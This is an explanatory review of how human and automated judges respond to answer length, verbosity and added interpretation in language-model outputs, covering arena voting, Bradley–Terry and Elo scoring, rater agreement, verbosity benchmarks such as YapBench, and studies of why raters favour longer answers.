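# Verbosity and Added Interpretation in Human Judgements of Language Model Answers, and Their Effect on Benchmarks

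## Preference votes, consistency ratings and scores

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Software can mark their answers to multiple-choice questions or sums, but many requests, such as for a cover letter or a travel plan, have no answer key. Researchers and developers therefore ask people to judge the answers, and turn the judgements into scores that they use to rank models.

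People who judge an answer may respond to its length as well as its correctness. If they reward length, a model may score higher because it gives more accurate advice, covers more of what the user needed, or just writes more. A score calculated from their votes doesn't distinguish these possibilities by itself.

### Comparing, grading and checking

Pairwise comparison is the usual way to judge chat models. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Chatbot Arena, a public website that the university research group LMSYS launched in spring 2023, made the format popular. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site doesn't set the prompts. Users who can't decide may keep chatting or choose "tie" or "both are bad", and all users learn the models' names only after voting. The site is now called Arena, and its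 *FAQ* states that votes on models whose names are visible don't count towards the rankings.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that collects votes while people use a chat application for ordinary work. The application occasionally shows the user a second answer, from a model other than the one they have been talking to, and asks them to choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". The ranking counts both of the last two as ties, so it does not show whether tied answers were good or bad. Pairwise scores are relative, and a model can win with poor answers if its opponents' answers are worse.

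The main alternative to preference votes is to show a rater one answer and ask for a grade, say from 1 to 10. Chiang and colleagues avoided this because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same standard, and one person may give a 7 where another gives a 5. Grading is easier to extend to many models, though. Six models make 15 possible pairs and fifty make 1,225, while a grader needs to look at each answer only once. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, weighed the same trade-off for automated graders and added that separate grades may miss small differences between two answers.

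Individual human grades are also noisy. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to calibrate automated judgements, human annotators graded answers from 0 to 4. Individual grades scored 0.57 on a reliability coefficient where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, which is below the level the coefficient's inventor treats as reliable. Grades averaged over a panel were more reliable, scoring 0.80 on a related measure.

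A consistency rater marks whether an answer agrees with a source document, a persona that the model is supposed to play, the earlier conversation, or a reference answer. Suppose a report says that a drug trial enrolled 120 patients. One summary gives that figure in a clumsy sentence, and another is well written but gives 210. Someone voting on preference without the report to hand may well pick the second, but a consistency rater has to mark it down for the wrong figure.

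### From votes to a score

The simplest summary of preference votes is the win rate, the share of a model's comparisons that it wins. The win rate depends on how ties are counted, so two published win rates are comparable only if ties were counted the same way in both. For example, if a model wins 45 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 25, its win rate is 60% (45 out of 75) when ties are excluded and 57.5% when each tie counts as half a win.

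A model's win rate also depends on which models it is compared with. A middling model will look strong if it has mostly been compared with weak ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore averaged each model's win rates over all the other models in their test, which works well when every pair has been compared. On a public site with dozens of models and new ones constantly being added, some pairs are compared much less often than others.

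The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use for sports and consumer tests. It gives every competitor a single number, its strength, and predicts the result of any meeting from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

When a and b have equal strengths, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. As a's strength rises above b's, the exponential shrinks and the probability approaches 1. It depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding 5 to every strength changes no prediction. Whoever runs the ranking therefore has to set a reference point, which Scale AI does by fixing one model, Llama 4 Maverick, at 1000.

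A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. It does this by minimizing the total penalty over all votes. The penalty for each vote is −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to that vote's outcome. If the formula gives A a 60% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.51 if A wins and 0.92 if A loses. With only two models, the difference in strength is easy to work out by hand. If A wins 60 votes and B wins 40, then a − b = ln(60/40) = 0.405.

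Leaderboards seldom print numbers like 0.405. They borrow the scale of the Elo ratings used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

If A is rated 1270 and B is rated 1200, A's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−70/400)) = 1/1.668, or about 60%. This matches the earlier 60-to-40 record because one unit of strength in the first formula equals about 174 Elo points. The expected win rate is 76% for a 200-point gap and 91% for a 400-point gap.

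A rating gap that looks large in a table can therefore mean only a modest advantage in head-to-head comparisons. In LMSYS's December update to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), two versions of GPT-4 had ratings of 1201 and 1152, which gives the higher-rated one a predicted win rate of 57%. Arena describes multiplying its coefficients by 400 and adding 1000 as purely cosmetic, but this yields the chess scale only if the fit used powers of ten. If the fit used the natural exponential, the multiplier has to be 174. Someone who confused the two would wrongly calculate a 54% win rate from a 70-point gap.

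True Elo ratings change after every game, so recent games count more. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS first used this method but replaced it in December 2023 with its own version of the Bradley–Terry fit, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. It reasoned that most models stay the same after release and that the order of the votes shouldn't matter, though it admitted that models a company hosts can change without notice.

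The formula assumes that all models can be placed on a single scale of strength. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. It cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. LMSYS's launch post for *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that predicted win rates matched the observed ones "relatively well" on its first 4,700 votes. Chiang and colleagues add that one can compute sound error margins even when the formula is only roughly true.

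Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it goes on the leaderboard. A thousand votes between two evenly matched models still leave the win rate uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, or roughly 20 Elo points. Arena now shows the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow next to each model's rank.

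More votes shrink the margin of error, but the score still doesn't separate the reasons for those votes. The formula has no term for them, so whatever makes voters prefer A's answers, whether accuracy, charm, layout or length, raises a. Some rankings add terms for length and formatting, an adjustment known as style control. Length-controlled win rates serve a similar purpose for automated judges.

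### Agreement between raters

A score also means little if the raters choose more or less at random. The basic check is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters independently give the same verdict. For larger groups, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes the usual solution, which is to count the pairs of raters who agree.

Suppose Ana and Ben prefer the first of two answers and Chloe prefers the second. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so agreement on this item is 1/3. If all three had picked the same answer, it would be 1. Over ten comparisons with six unanimous votes and four splits, average agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10, or 73%.

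That is less impressive than it sounds, because three people tossing coins would reach 50%. (With a tie as a third equally likely option, chance agreement falls to a third.) Researchers correct for this with a coefficient called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ana, Ben and Chloe it comes to about 0.47, a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. Artstein and Poesio describe two raters who each put 95% of items in the same category. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

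Reported agreement on preference votes varies a good deal. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, pairs of annotators picked the same answer 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, had three raters, whose three pairings agreed on 61%, 49% and 63% of choices. The 49% is no better than chance. Zheng and colleagues found that their raters, mostly graduate students, agreed on 81% of votes on the first question of each conversation excluding ties, and 63% including them. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. People and GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed on about 70% of votes between closely matched models and on nearly all votes when one model was far stronger.

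High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses to the same event who share a prejudice and are both wrong. If a confident tone sways every rater, they will all choose the most confident answer, whether or not it is true. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case of this kind, in which both people and automated judges shifted towards answers with fake references, regardless of correctness.

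Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 Arena comparisons afresh, fact-checking each answer with a search engine for three to five minutes. The ordinary users agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no single right answer, and the extra disagreement between users and experts mostly to users' mistakes, including overlooking factual errors. More votes from equally hurried users wouldn't remove these mistakes.

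### Automatic scores

Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, so much evaluation relies on software. The oldest kind of automatic score is the reference metric, which compares an answer with a reference answer written beforehand by a person. Well-known metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. They suit tasks like translation better than open-ended questions, where a good answer may share few words with the reference.

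An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates answers. It can choose between two answers, grade one on its own, or grade one against a reference. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators often run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and record a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

Developers mostly validate such judges by their agreement with people, so the same cautions apply. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with expert votes, the better judges matched human choices about 85% of the time, but their kappa was only about 0.48. Correcting for chance, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can't account for the whole drop, since 85% agreement on an even two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.70. Ties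 are the likelier explanation, because the 85% leaves them out and the kappa seems to include them. GPT-4's results in the study by Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this. It agreed with people on 85% of votes without ties and 66% with them, and 66% agreement, with a one-in-three chance of agreeing at random, gives a kappa of 0.49.

Norman and colleagues also gave the judges the same pairs several times. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts each time but still strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons, although every pair appeared in both orders.

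A reward model produces a third kind of automatic score. Developers train a language model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, so that it learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A reward model scores one answer at a time, whereas the Bradley–Terry scores on a leaderboard rate whole models. Developers use the reward model's scores to train chat models. Any feature of the text that helps to predict the raters' choices can raise the score, whether or not it made the answer better.

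## Length, verbosity and thoroughness

Length is one such feature, and the easiest to measure. A program can count an answer's words, characters or tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write). Characters are the safest unit for comparing models from different companies, because each company's software splits text into tokens differently.

Verbosity is length beyond what the request calls for. A 300-word answer is verbose if the user asked for the capital of Australia, but too short if they asked for a long essay. Many papers use the word more loosely. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of language models, plots "verbosity" as the number of output tokens. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) also equates it with length, but notes that some tasks need longer answers than others.

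Thoroughness is how much of the relevant information an answer covers, and padding is text that adds no information. Padding makes an answer verbose, but so can new facts the user has no use for.

### Four answers to a tenant

Suppose a tenant writes, "I rent a flat and the heating has been broken for two weeks. What should I do?" Here are four possible answers.

- Concise (27 words): "Report the fault to your landlord in writing today and ask for a repair date. If nothing happens within a week, contact your local council's housing team."
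- Padded (66 words): "You have asked what to do about heating that has been broken for two weeks. There are some steps that you can take. Report the fault to your landlord in writing today and ask for a repair date. If nothing happens within a week, contact your local council's housing team. In summary, write to your landlord first, and if that doesn't work, go to the council."
- Thorough (66 words): "Report the fault to your landlord in writing today and ask for a repair date. If nothing happens within a week, contact your local council's housing team. Keep copies of every message, since the council may ask for them. Ask your landlord to lend you electric heaters until the repair is done. Don't stop paying rent, because arrears could give your landlord grounds to evict you."
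- Interpretive (66 words): "Two weeks without heating must be miserable, and it sounds as if your landlord has been ignoring you. You're probably worried about causing trouble, and after so many cold nights you may feel that nobody is on your side. Report the fault to your landlord in writing today and ask for a repair date. If nothing happens within a week, contact your local council's housing team."

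All four answers contain the same 27 words of advice, and the last three add 39 words each. The padded answer uses them to restate the question, announce the advice and repeat it, so it is more verbose than the concise answer but no more thorough. The thorough answer adds three useful steps. "What should I do?" is broad enough to cover them, so the extra length isn't verbosity. If the tenant had asked only whom to contact first, the same answer would be verbose even though it contains no padding.

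The interpretive answer makes new claims but adds no step, so its extra words are neither padding nor more thorough advice. One claim is that the landlord is ignoring the tenant, who never wrote this and may not have told the landlord yet. Situational interpretation is a working term for text that goes beyond what the user wrote about their circumstances, aims or feelings.

### Checking what an answer covers

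To measure thoroughness, an evaluator needs a list of what a good answer should contain. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys write 413 legal research questions, each with a reference answer and a checklist of about nine required points. The share of these points that an answer satisfies, weighted by importance, roughly measures thoroughness, although it also depends on whether the answer gets the law right.

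The attorneys' answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words and earned 85.6% of the available weight, while GPT-5.5 earned 83.4% with about 990 words. Across the 13 models tested, those with longer answers tended to get more questions fully right, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Drozdov and colleagues attribute this to the models' underlying ability. They read the answers to a small public sample of questions and found that most of the extra length was headings, background and discussion of points that nobody disputed.

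Long answers can also leave things out. In *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 engineers compared model answers with accepted human answers to 363 questions about chip-design languages. They found unnecessary background or summaries in 69.1% of the model answers and 5.8% of the human ones, yet 49.0% of the model answers didn't fully cover the human answer. They separately flagged repeated, overlapping or off-topic solutions in 65.7% of model answers and 4.4% of human ones. A second solution that repackages the first is padding, but one that works differently adds new content, whether or not the reader wanted it.

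The engineers still found the model's answer more readable in 58.3% of cases. But they could see which answer came from a model, so their expectations may have influenced all these figures.

An answer that includes more also has more chances to be wrong. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that read images, compared two tests of image captions. Long lists of details scored well on the test of how much a caption covered, but badly on the test of how much of it was accurate.

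Shortening an answer can remove useful content as well as padding. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) describes a method that stops a model from writing once its answer looks complete. The method cut output by 47.6% across three small models without breaking answers off mid-structure, but an answer can end properly and still lack some of the information the user requested.

### Rating verbosity from 1 to 5

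People can also rate verbosity directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a collection of more than 40,000 human comparisons assembled by the chip company NVIDIA. Its annotators rated each answer on this scale, relative to the length that the prompt would lead one to expect:

| Rating | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succinct | As concise as possible, with nothing beyond the request |
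| 2 | Pretty short | On the short side, but some words or details could still go |
| 3 | Intermediate length | Long enough for a full response, neither wordy nor especially concise |
| 4 | Moderately long | On the long side, but not yet fully detailed or rambling |
| 5 | Verbose | Particularly long, wordy or detailed for what the prompt requested |

A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, but an answer that also restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different ratings, depending on the prompt. The 27-word answer to the tenant is succinct as a reply to "What should I do?" but would be verbose as a reply to "Should I tell my landlord, yes or no?"

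The scale doesn't separate padding from content. A rating of 5 covers both repetition and "rich and insightful detail", so the padded and thorough answers to the tenant could get the same rating. The annotators instead marked an answer down for irrelevant text under clarity and for missing information under correctness. They weren't normally supposed to let verbosity affect which answer they preferred, but if two answers seemed tied, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one.

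Annotators also wrote a short reason for each preference, and 31.2% of the reasons contained a word that Wang and colleagues associate with verbosity. Their list includes "thorough" and "comprehensive" as well as "verbose" and "concise", so the figure covers remarks about content as well as length.

### Counting the excess

A benchmark called YapBench replaces the rater's impression with a count. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, published it in January 2026. They wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 prompts, meaning the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. An answer's score is the number of characters beyond that minimum:

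YapScore = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the model's answer and B is the length of the minimal one. The minimal answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", one character long. A 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about pressure and impurities scores 146.

The prompts fall into three groups: 60 vague or empty messages such as "help" or "42", which call for a brief clarifying question or acknowledgement; 126 simple factual questions; and 118 requests for a single line of code. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores in the three groups.

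Among 76 models and model settings, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest index at 22.7 characters, and GLM-4.5 had the highest at 1,427. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A single model's excess length could also vary widely between groups. GPT-5's median excess was 8.5 characters on factual questions and 272.5 on vague messages, while Grok 4.1 Fast's was 263 on factual questions and 27 on vague ones.

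YapBench measures verbosity, whether or not the excess is padding. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash's reply included the atomic number of molybdenum and the shirt number of the baseball player Jackie Robinson, which are true but which the user hadn't asked for. *ConCISE* (2025) proposes a measure of padding instead. It uses a language model to summarise an answer and delete words from it, and penalises redundant text. Borisov and colleagues object that this compares an answer only with shorter versions of itself, not with what the task required.

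Borisov and colleagues' own score has limits too. It doesn't check correctness, so a wrong one-word answer gets a zero, the best possible score. It also works only where people agree on a minimal answer, and they rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. They might well have rewritten or dropped the tenant's question. If the concise answer were the baseline for that question, the other three would each have 39 excess words, and the count alone wouldn't distinguish the padding from the useful steps.

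### Verbosity and uncertainty

One early explanation for verbose answers was that models write more when they are unsure. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) called this verbosity compensation and likened it to human hesitation. The paper defined it as giving a response that could be compressed without losing information when the prompt had asked for a concise one.

Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, asked for a single phrase if possible, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o exceeded the limit on 29% of questions on average. The 50.40% in the paper's abstract is its result on one of the five datasets. The limit is cruder than the definition of a verbose response as one that could be compressed without losing information. For example, the paper lists "Pig, donkey, rabbit" as a verbose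 response to a question about costumes, where the right answer was "Bunny costumes". That response is wrong, but it can't be shortened without losing information.

To compare accuracy, Zhang and colleagues used recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response:

gap = average recall of concise responses − average recall of verbose responses

If the correct answer is "bunny costumes" and the response is "rabbit costumes", recall is 50%. Adding words can never lower recall, so the measure gives verbose responses an advantage if anything. Verbose responses still scored 12.07 percentage points lower than concise ones on average. The largest gap was 27.61 points, for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers. In a few cases verbose responses scored higher, including by 9 points for Claude 3 Haiku on one dataset. Uncertainty rose with response length in the four models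 that Zhang and colleagues tested for it.

These findings don't show that the extra words caused the mistakes, because a hard question could make a model both wordy and wrong. Later studies confirm the association, but length doesn't reliably show whether a single answer is wrong. *U-Space* (2026) found that on four benchmarks, the median length of the reasoning text was 1.33 to 4.79 times as great for wrong answers as for correct ones, though the two groups' lengths overlapped a good deal. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that on one benchmark, ranking outputs by length put a correct one ahead of a wrong one 96.5% of the time. Length was a much weaker guide on multiple-choice questions.

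Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested whether answer length affects accuracy by imposing word limits. On 115 problems, the limits raised large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%. But Hakim had picked those problems because large models did worse on them than small ones, so some improvement was likely under any new prompt. The limits also did not close the gap between large and small models on BoolQ, a reading test where the models had to combine information from several sentences.

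Longer replies may also do harm later in a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports that they were associated with worse results on five of six tasks, and suggests that this is because they contain more assumptions, which cause confusion in later turns. The interpretive answer to the tenant could cause this problem if the model later treated the landlord's neglect as a fact.

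### Hard cases

Some text is useful to only a few readers. Suppose the answer to the tenant also included, "If you smell gas, leave the building and call the gas emergency line before anything else", and that this mattered to one reader in fifty. The sentence adds new information, so it isn't padding, but it would count as excess by YapBench's standard of a typical user. At 240 words a minute, it takes four seconds to read, so the 49 people who don't need it lose a little over three minutes between them. Warning someone about a gas leak is easily worth that time, but saving one reader a minute of paperwork wouldn't be. Whether a caveat makes an answer more thorough or just more verbose therefore depends on how much it helps the readers who need it, as well as how likely a reader is to need it.

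Worked reasoning can help the model as well as the reader. If the tenant asks for half the rent back for 14 days of a 30-day month, at £900 a month, the answer might show that 900 × 14/30 × 1/2 = £210. The working is verbose if the tenant wanted only the figure, but it lets them check the sum, and writing it out first may make the figure more likely to be right. When Hakim asked for final answers with no working, accuracy fell in both small and large models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* found that general wordiness did not improve accuracy, while step-by-step reasoning helped on some tasks, though on fewer as models grew larger. Many models now reason in a separate text, so they can work through a problem at length and still give the tenant a short answer. YapBench does not count this text when the provider reports it separately.

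Restating the question is usually padding, as in the first sentence of the padded answer, which only repeats what the tenant has just written. A restatement is informative when the request has more than one plausible meaning. For example, "I take it you want the heating repaired, not to end your tenancy" shows how the model has interpreted the request, so a tenant who wants to leave can correct the mistake straight away.

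## Why raters choose the longer or the shorter answer

A rater may prefer the tenant's 66-word thorough answer to the 27-word concise one because they want the extra steps. Another may prefer the padded answer, which has no extra steps, because it seems to have taken more work. Both votes count as wins for the longer answer, so a vote count alone can't distinguish the two motives.

### How often the longer answer wins

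*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected one of the larger sets of comparisons. Native speakers of ten Indian languages wrote 20 questions in each, half about local culture and the rest about health and finance. Raters used their phones to compare 21,690 pairs of answers from 30 models. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided, with a three-way split counting as a tie. GPT-4 also judged the same pairs.

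Longer answers won more often than shorter ones. Their advantage grew with the gap in length until the gap reached about 100 words, then shrank. When the gap was between 40 and 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often.

The causes of the rise and the fall aren't obvious. Watts and colleagues capped answers at 300 words and suspect that the much longer ones contained gibberish, because models often write these languages badly. If so, raters were rejecting bad text, and the fall doesn't show that they were tired of reading. The rise may have occurred because the best models wrote longer answers. Comparing long and short answers from the same model would rule that out.

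Watts and colleagues read some of the answers themselves and found that raters tended to like good formatting, everyday language and explanations with examples, and examples make an answer longer. The raters also recorded spoken reasons for their choices, so someone could count how often they mentioned length.

### More of what the reader wanted

Raters may choose a longer answer because it has room for more content. Some of the best evidence comes from summaries, which raters can compare with the source text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained models on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. The models learnt to write longer summaries than the human-written ones in the dataset, and people preferred the larger model's summaries about 70% of the time.

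Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much of this preference was due to length by fitting a formula much like Bradley–Terry, with an extra term for the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. When they set that term to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, the preference fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Raters also scored coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, and models with better coverage tended to get better overall scores.

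A second test used news articles, with summaries graded from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of an article, used as a summary, averaged 6.23. The summaries published with the articles averaged 5.54, but they were a third shorter. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that at equal length the opening sentences would have scored 5.68, so length accounts for about 80% of the gap. The result surprised them, so they read the raters' explanations in the 20 cases where the opening sentences won by 3 points or more. The raters were mostly right to mark these published summaries down, since 13 of them left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article.

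Stiennon and colleagues also asked people to improve existing summaries, and had others choose between the old and new versions. The new version won 88.6% of the time if it was longer and 76.2% if it was shorter. The difference could come from a preference for length, or from editors cutting things that another reader wanted. The larger reward model, trained on choices like these, agreed with people about the longer versions but scored the shorter ones above the originals only 66% of the time.

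If coverage were the whole explanation, length would no longer predict people's choices once one had accounted for content. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, tried to do this with about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo rated both answers on properties such as politeness, clarity and richness of information, and a program counted the words. For each of 29 properties, the comparison got +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. Li and colleagues then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of these marks in place of the difference in strength:

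α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉

Each φ is one of those +1, 0 or −1 marks, and each α is the weight voters seem to give that property. Length counted only when the shorter answer had fewer than 70% as many words as the longer one.

Length was among the three properties people valued most in four of the ten kinds of ordinary request: advice, factual questions, code, and "communication" (chitchat and value judgements), where it ranked first. The analysis had a separate term for richness of information, so people seem to have responded to something about length besides the information. But richness was only rated from 0 to 3. Two answers with the top rating count as equally informative even if one has twice as many facts, so the apparent effect of length could reflect those extra facts.

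The tenant's concise and padded answers would make a cleaner test because they contain the same advice, so coverage couldn't explain a preference for the padded one. Stiennon and colleagues ran a crude version of this test on their reward models, though not on people. They compared a post's title with the same title repeated twice. The smaller model scored the plain title higher 84.6% of the time, and the larger model only 58.4%.

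### Insurance against an unknown need

A rater judging answers to another person's question often has to guess what that person needed. If the question came from a tenant, for example, the rater may not know whether the tenant has already written to the landlord. An answer that covers both cases is a safer choice, even though the tenant won't need half of it.

Programmers face a similar choice between one solution and several. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with the accepted human answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. They noticed that ChatGPT often added extra solutions, and they cite earlier research in which the site's users preferred posts with several solutions. That preference fits the insurance explanation, but people may also just like having a choice.

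One could test whether people choose long answers as insurance by telling half of the raters exactly what the user needs. If they do, the informed raters should choose long answers less often. Neither Watts and colleagues nor Li and colleagues made this comparison. Li and colleagues did look separately at 459 requests whose intent was unclear, and length was not among the three qualities people valued most, which were relevance, clarifying the intent and avoiding severe errors. However, Arena's voters wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they meant and had less need of insurance than a paid rater would.

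### A sign that the writer knows the subject

People may also trust a long answer more because they assume only someone who knows a subject can say a lot about it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how length affects trust. A language model answered multiple-choice or trivia questions, then explained each answer at three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. In total, 179 people each saw 40 questions, with one explanation per question, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

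The extra words couldn't make an answer more accurate, since the model had already chosen it. People still trusted it more with a short explanation than with none, and more again with a long one. The Bayes factor, which says how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect, was over 100 for the first difference and 25 for the second. (Wording mattered too: people trusted "I am sure" more than "I am not sure".)

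The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by how often a participant trusted a randomly chosen right answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure.

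This experiment almost isolates the effect of length, but the long explanations contained reasons. A reader who knows no physics might sensibly think that an answer with reasons is more likely to be right, even though these models would also write reasons for a wrong answer. Replacing the reasons with padding would show whether length alone is enough to increase trust. Participants also judged one answer at a time, so the experiment measured trust, not preference.

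The participants seem unlikely to have chosen longer answers as a reward for effort, because they knew they were judging a language model, which can write 100 words in seconds.

Evaluators may treat other visible features in the same way. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed a group of evaluators through three rounds of judging and found that they considered dense answers with many references good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. It adds that the density hid contradictions and factual errors.

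### Raters who can't check, or don't

If people fall back on length because they can't judge the content, length should matter less to raters who are better at checking. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answers to 40 general questions. Some were correct and others had factual or language errors, and each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. A crowd of 377 online workers judged all 5,280 pairs. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of them. These are some of the resulting Elo ratings:

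| Version | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score with the crowd by 121 points, while putting several major errors into the long version lowered it by only 66. The crowd therefore ranked the long answer with errors above the short correct one, with an expected win rate of 58%. The experts ranked the short correct answer higher, with an expected win rate of 69%.

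Wu and Aji conclude that the experts were the least biased towards length, but the experts marked down the short correct answer by 133 points, slightly more than the crowd did. They differed from the crowd in penalising errors more heavily. The experts' ratings are rough, since some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons. Marking down the short answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, because a 50-word answer contains less than a 100-word one.

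The major errors were easy to spot. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone could doubt this advice without looking it up, so the crowd raters probably weren't reading carefully, even though Wu and Aji made them wait 20 seconds before each vote.

Arena's voters also paid little attention to errors. Li and colleagues estimate that, other things being equal, people choose the answer with fewer severe errors 63% of the time. The figure is 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, which amounts to no preference. GPT-4 Turbo's figure for severe errors was 76%, but this partly reflects consistency with its own judgements, because it was also used to identify the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, similarly found that factual errors lowered overall quality scores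 much less than a refusal to answer did.

Kabir and colleagues gave 12 programmers, mostly students, 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The participants could run the code and search the web, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. When asked why, seven of them said that ChatGPT's explanations had seemed logical and its solutions comprehensive and easy to read.

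Six of the 12 participants blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors. With so few participants, they could easily have missed one. The answers also came from the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, and 52% of the 517 contained mistakes, far more than a rater would see today.

A better test would give a random subset of raters the means and time to check the answers, then compare how much length matters to each group. Kabir and colleagues gave everyone the same tools, and Wu and Aji's two groups differed in much more than their ability to check.

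### The cost of reading

Annotators in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna and colleagues, 2021) spent about two minutes on each pair of answers and said that paragraph-length answers made the task hard. Choosing the shorter answer doesn't save raters time, because they are supposed to read both before they choose. Watts and colleagues paid their raters 10 rupees per judgement regardless of answer length, and these raters still leaned towards longer answers. A person who uses a chatbot every day does save time when its answers are shorter, so votes on pairs may understate how much users care about brevity.

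A user study in *Aura* (2026) seems to show that people prefer concise answers. The assistant it tested, also called Aura, adapts its answers to the user's emotional state as it writes. Of 20 participants, 11 ranked Aura first, five chose Llama 3 and four chose GPT-4o. Participants described Aura as concise and "no-nonsense". Some found GPT-4o's detail overwhelming, while others praised it.

Aura differed from the other two in more than length, so the study doesn't show that brevity was the reason it won. If Aura won by being less work to read, people should have found it less demanding. They rated it 2.15 for how demanding it was, against 2.20 for GPT-4o, a negligible difference given how widely the ratings varied. A more direct test would show people long and short versions of the same answers and give some people less time.

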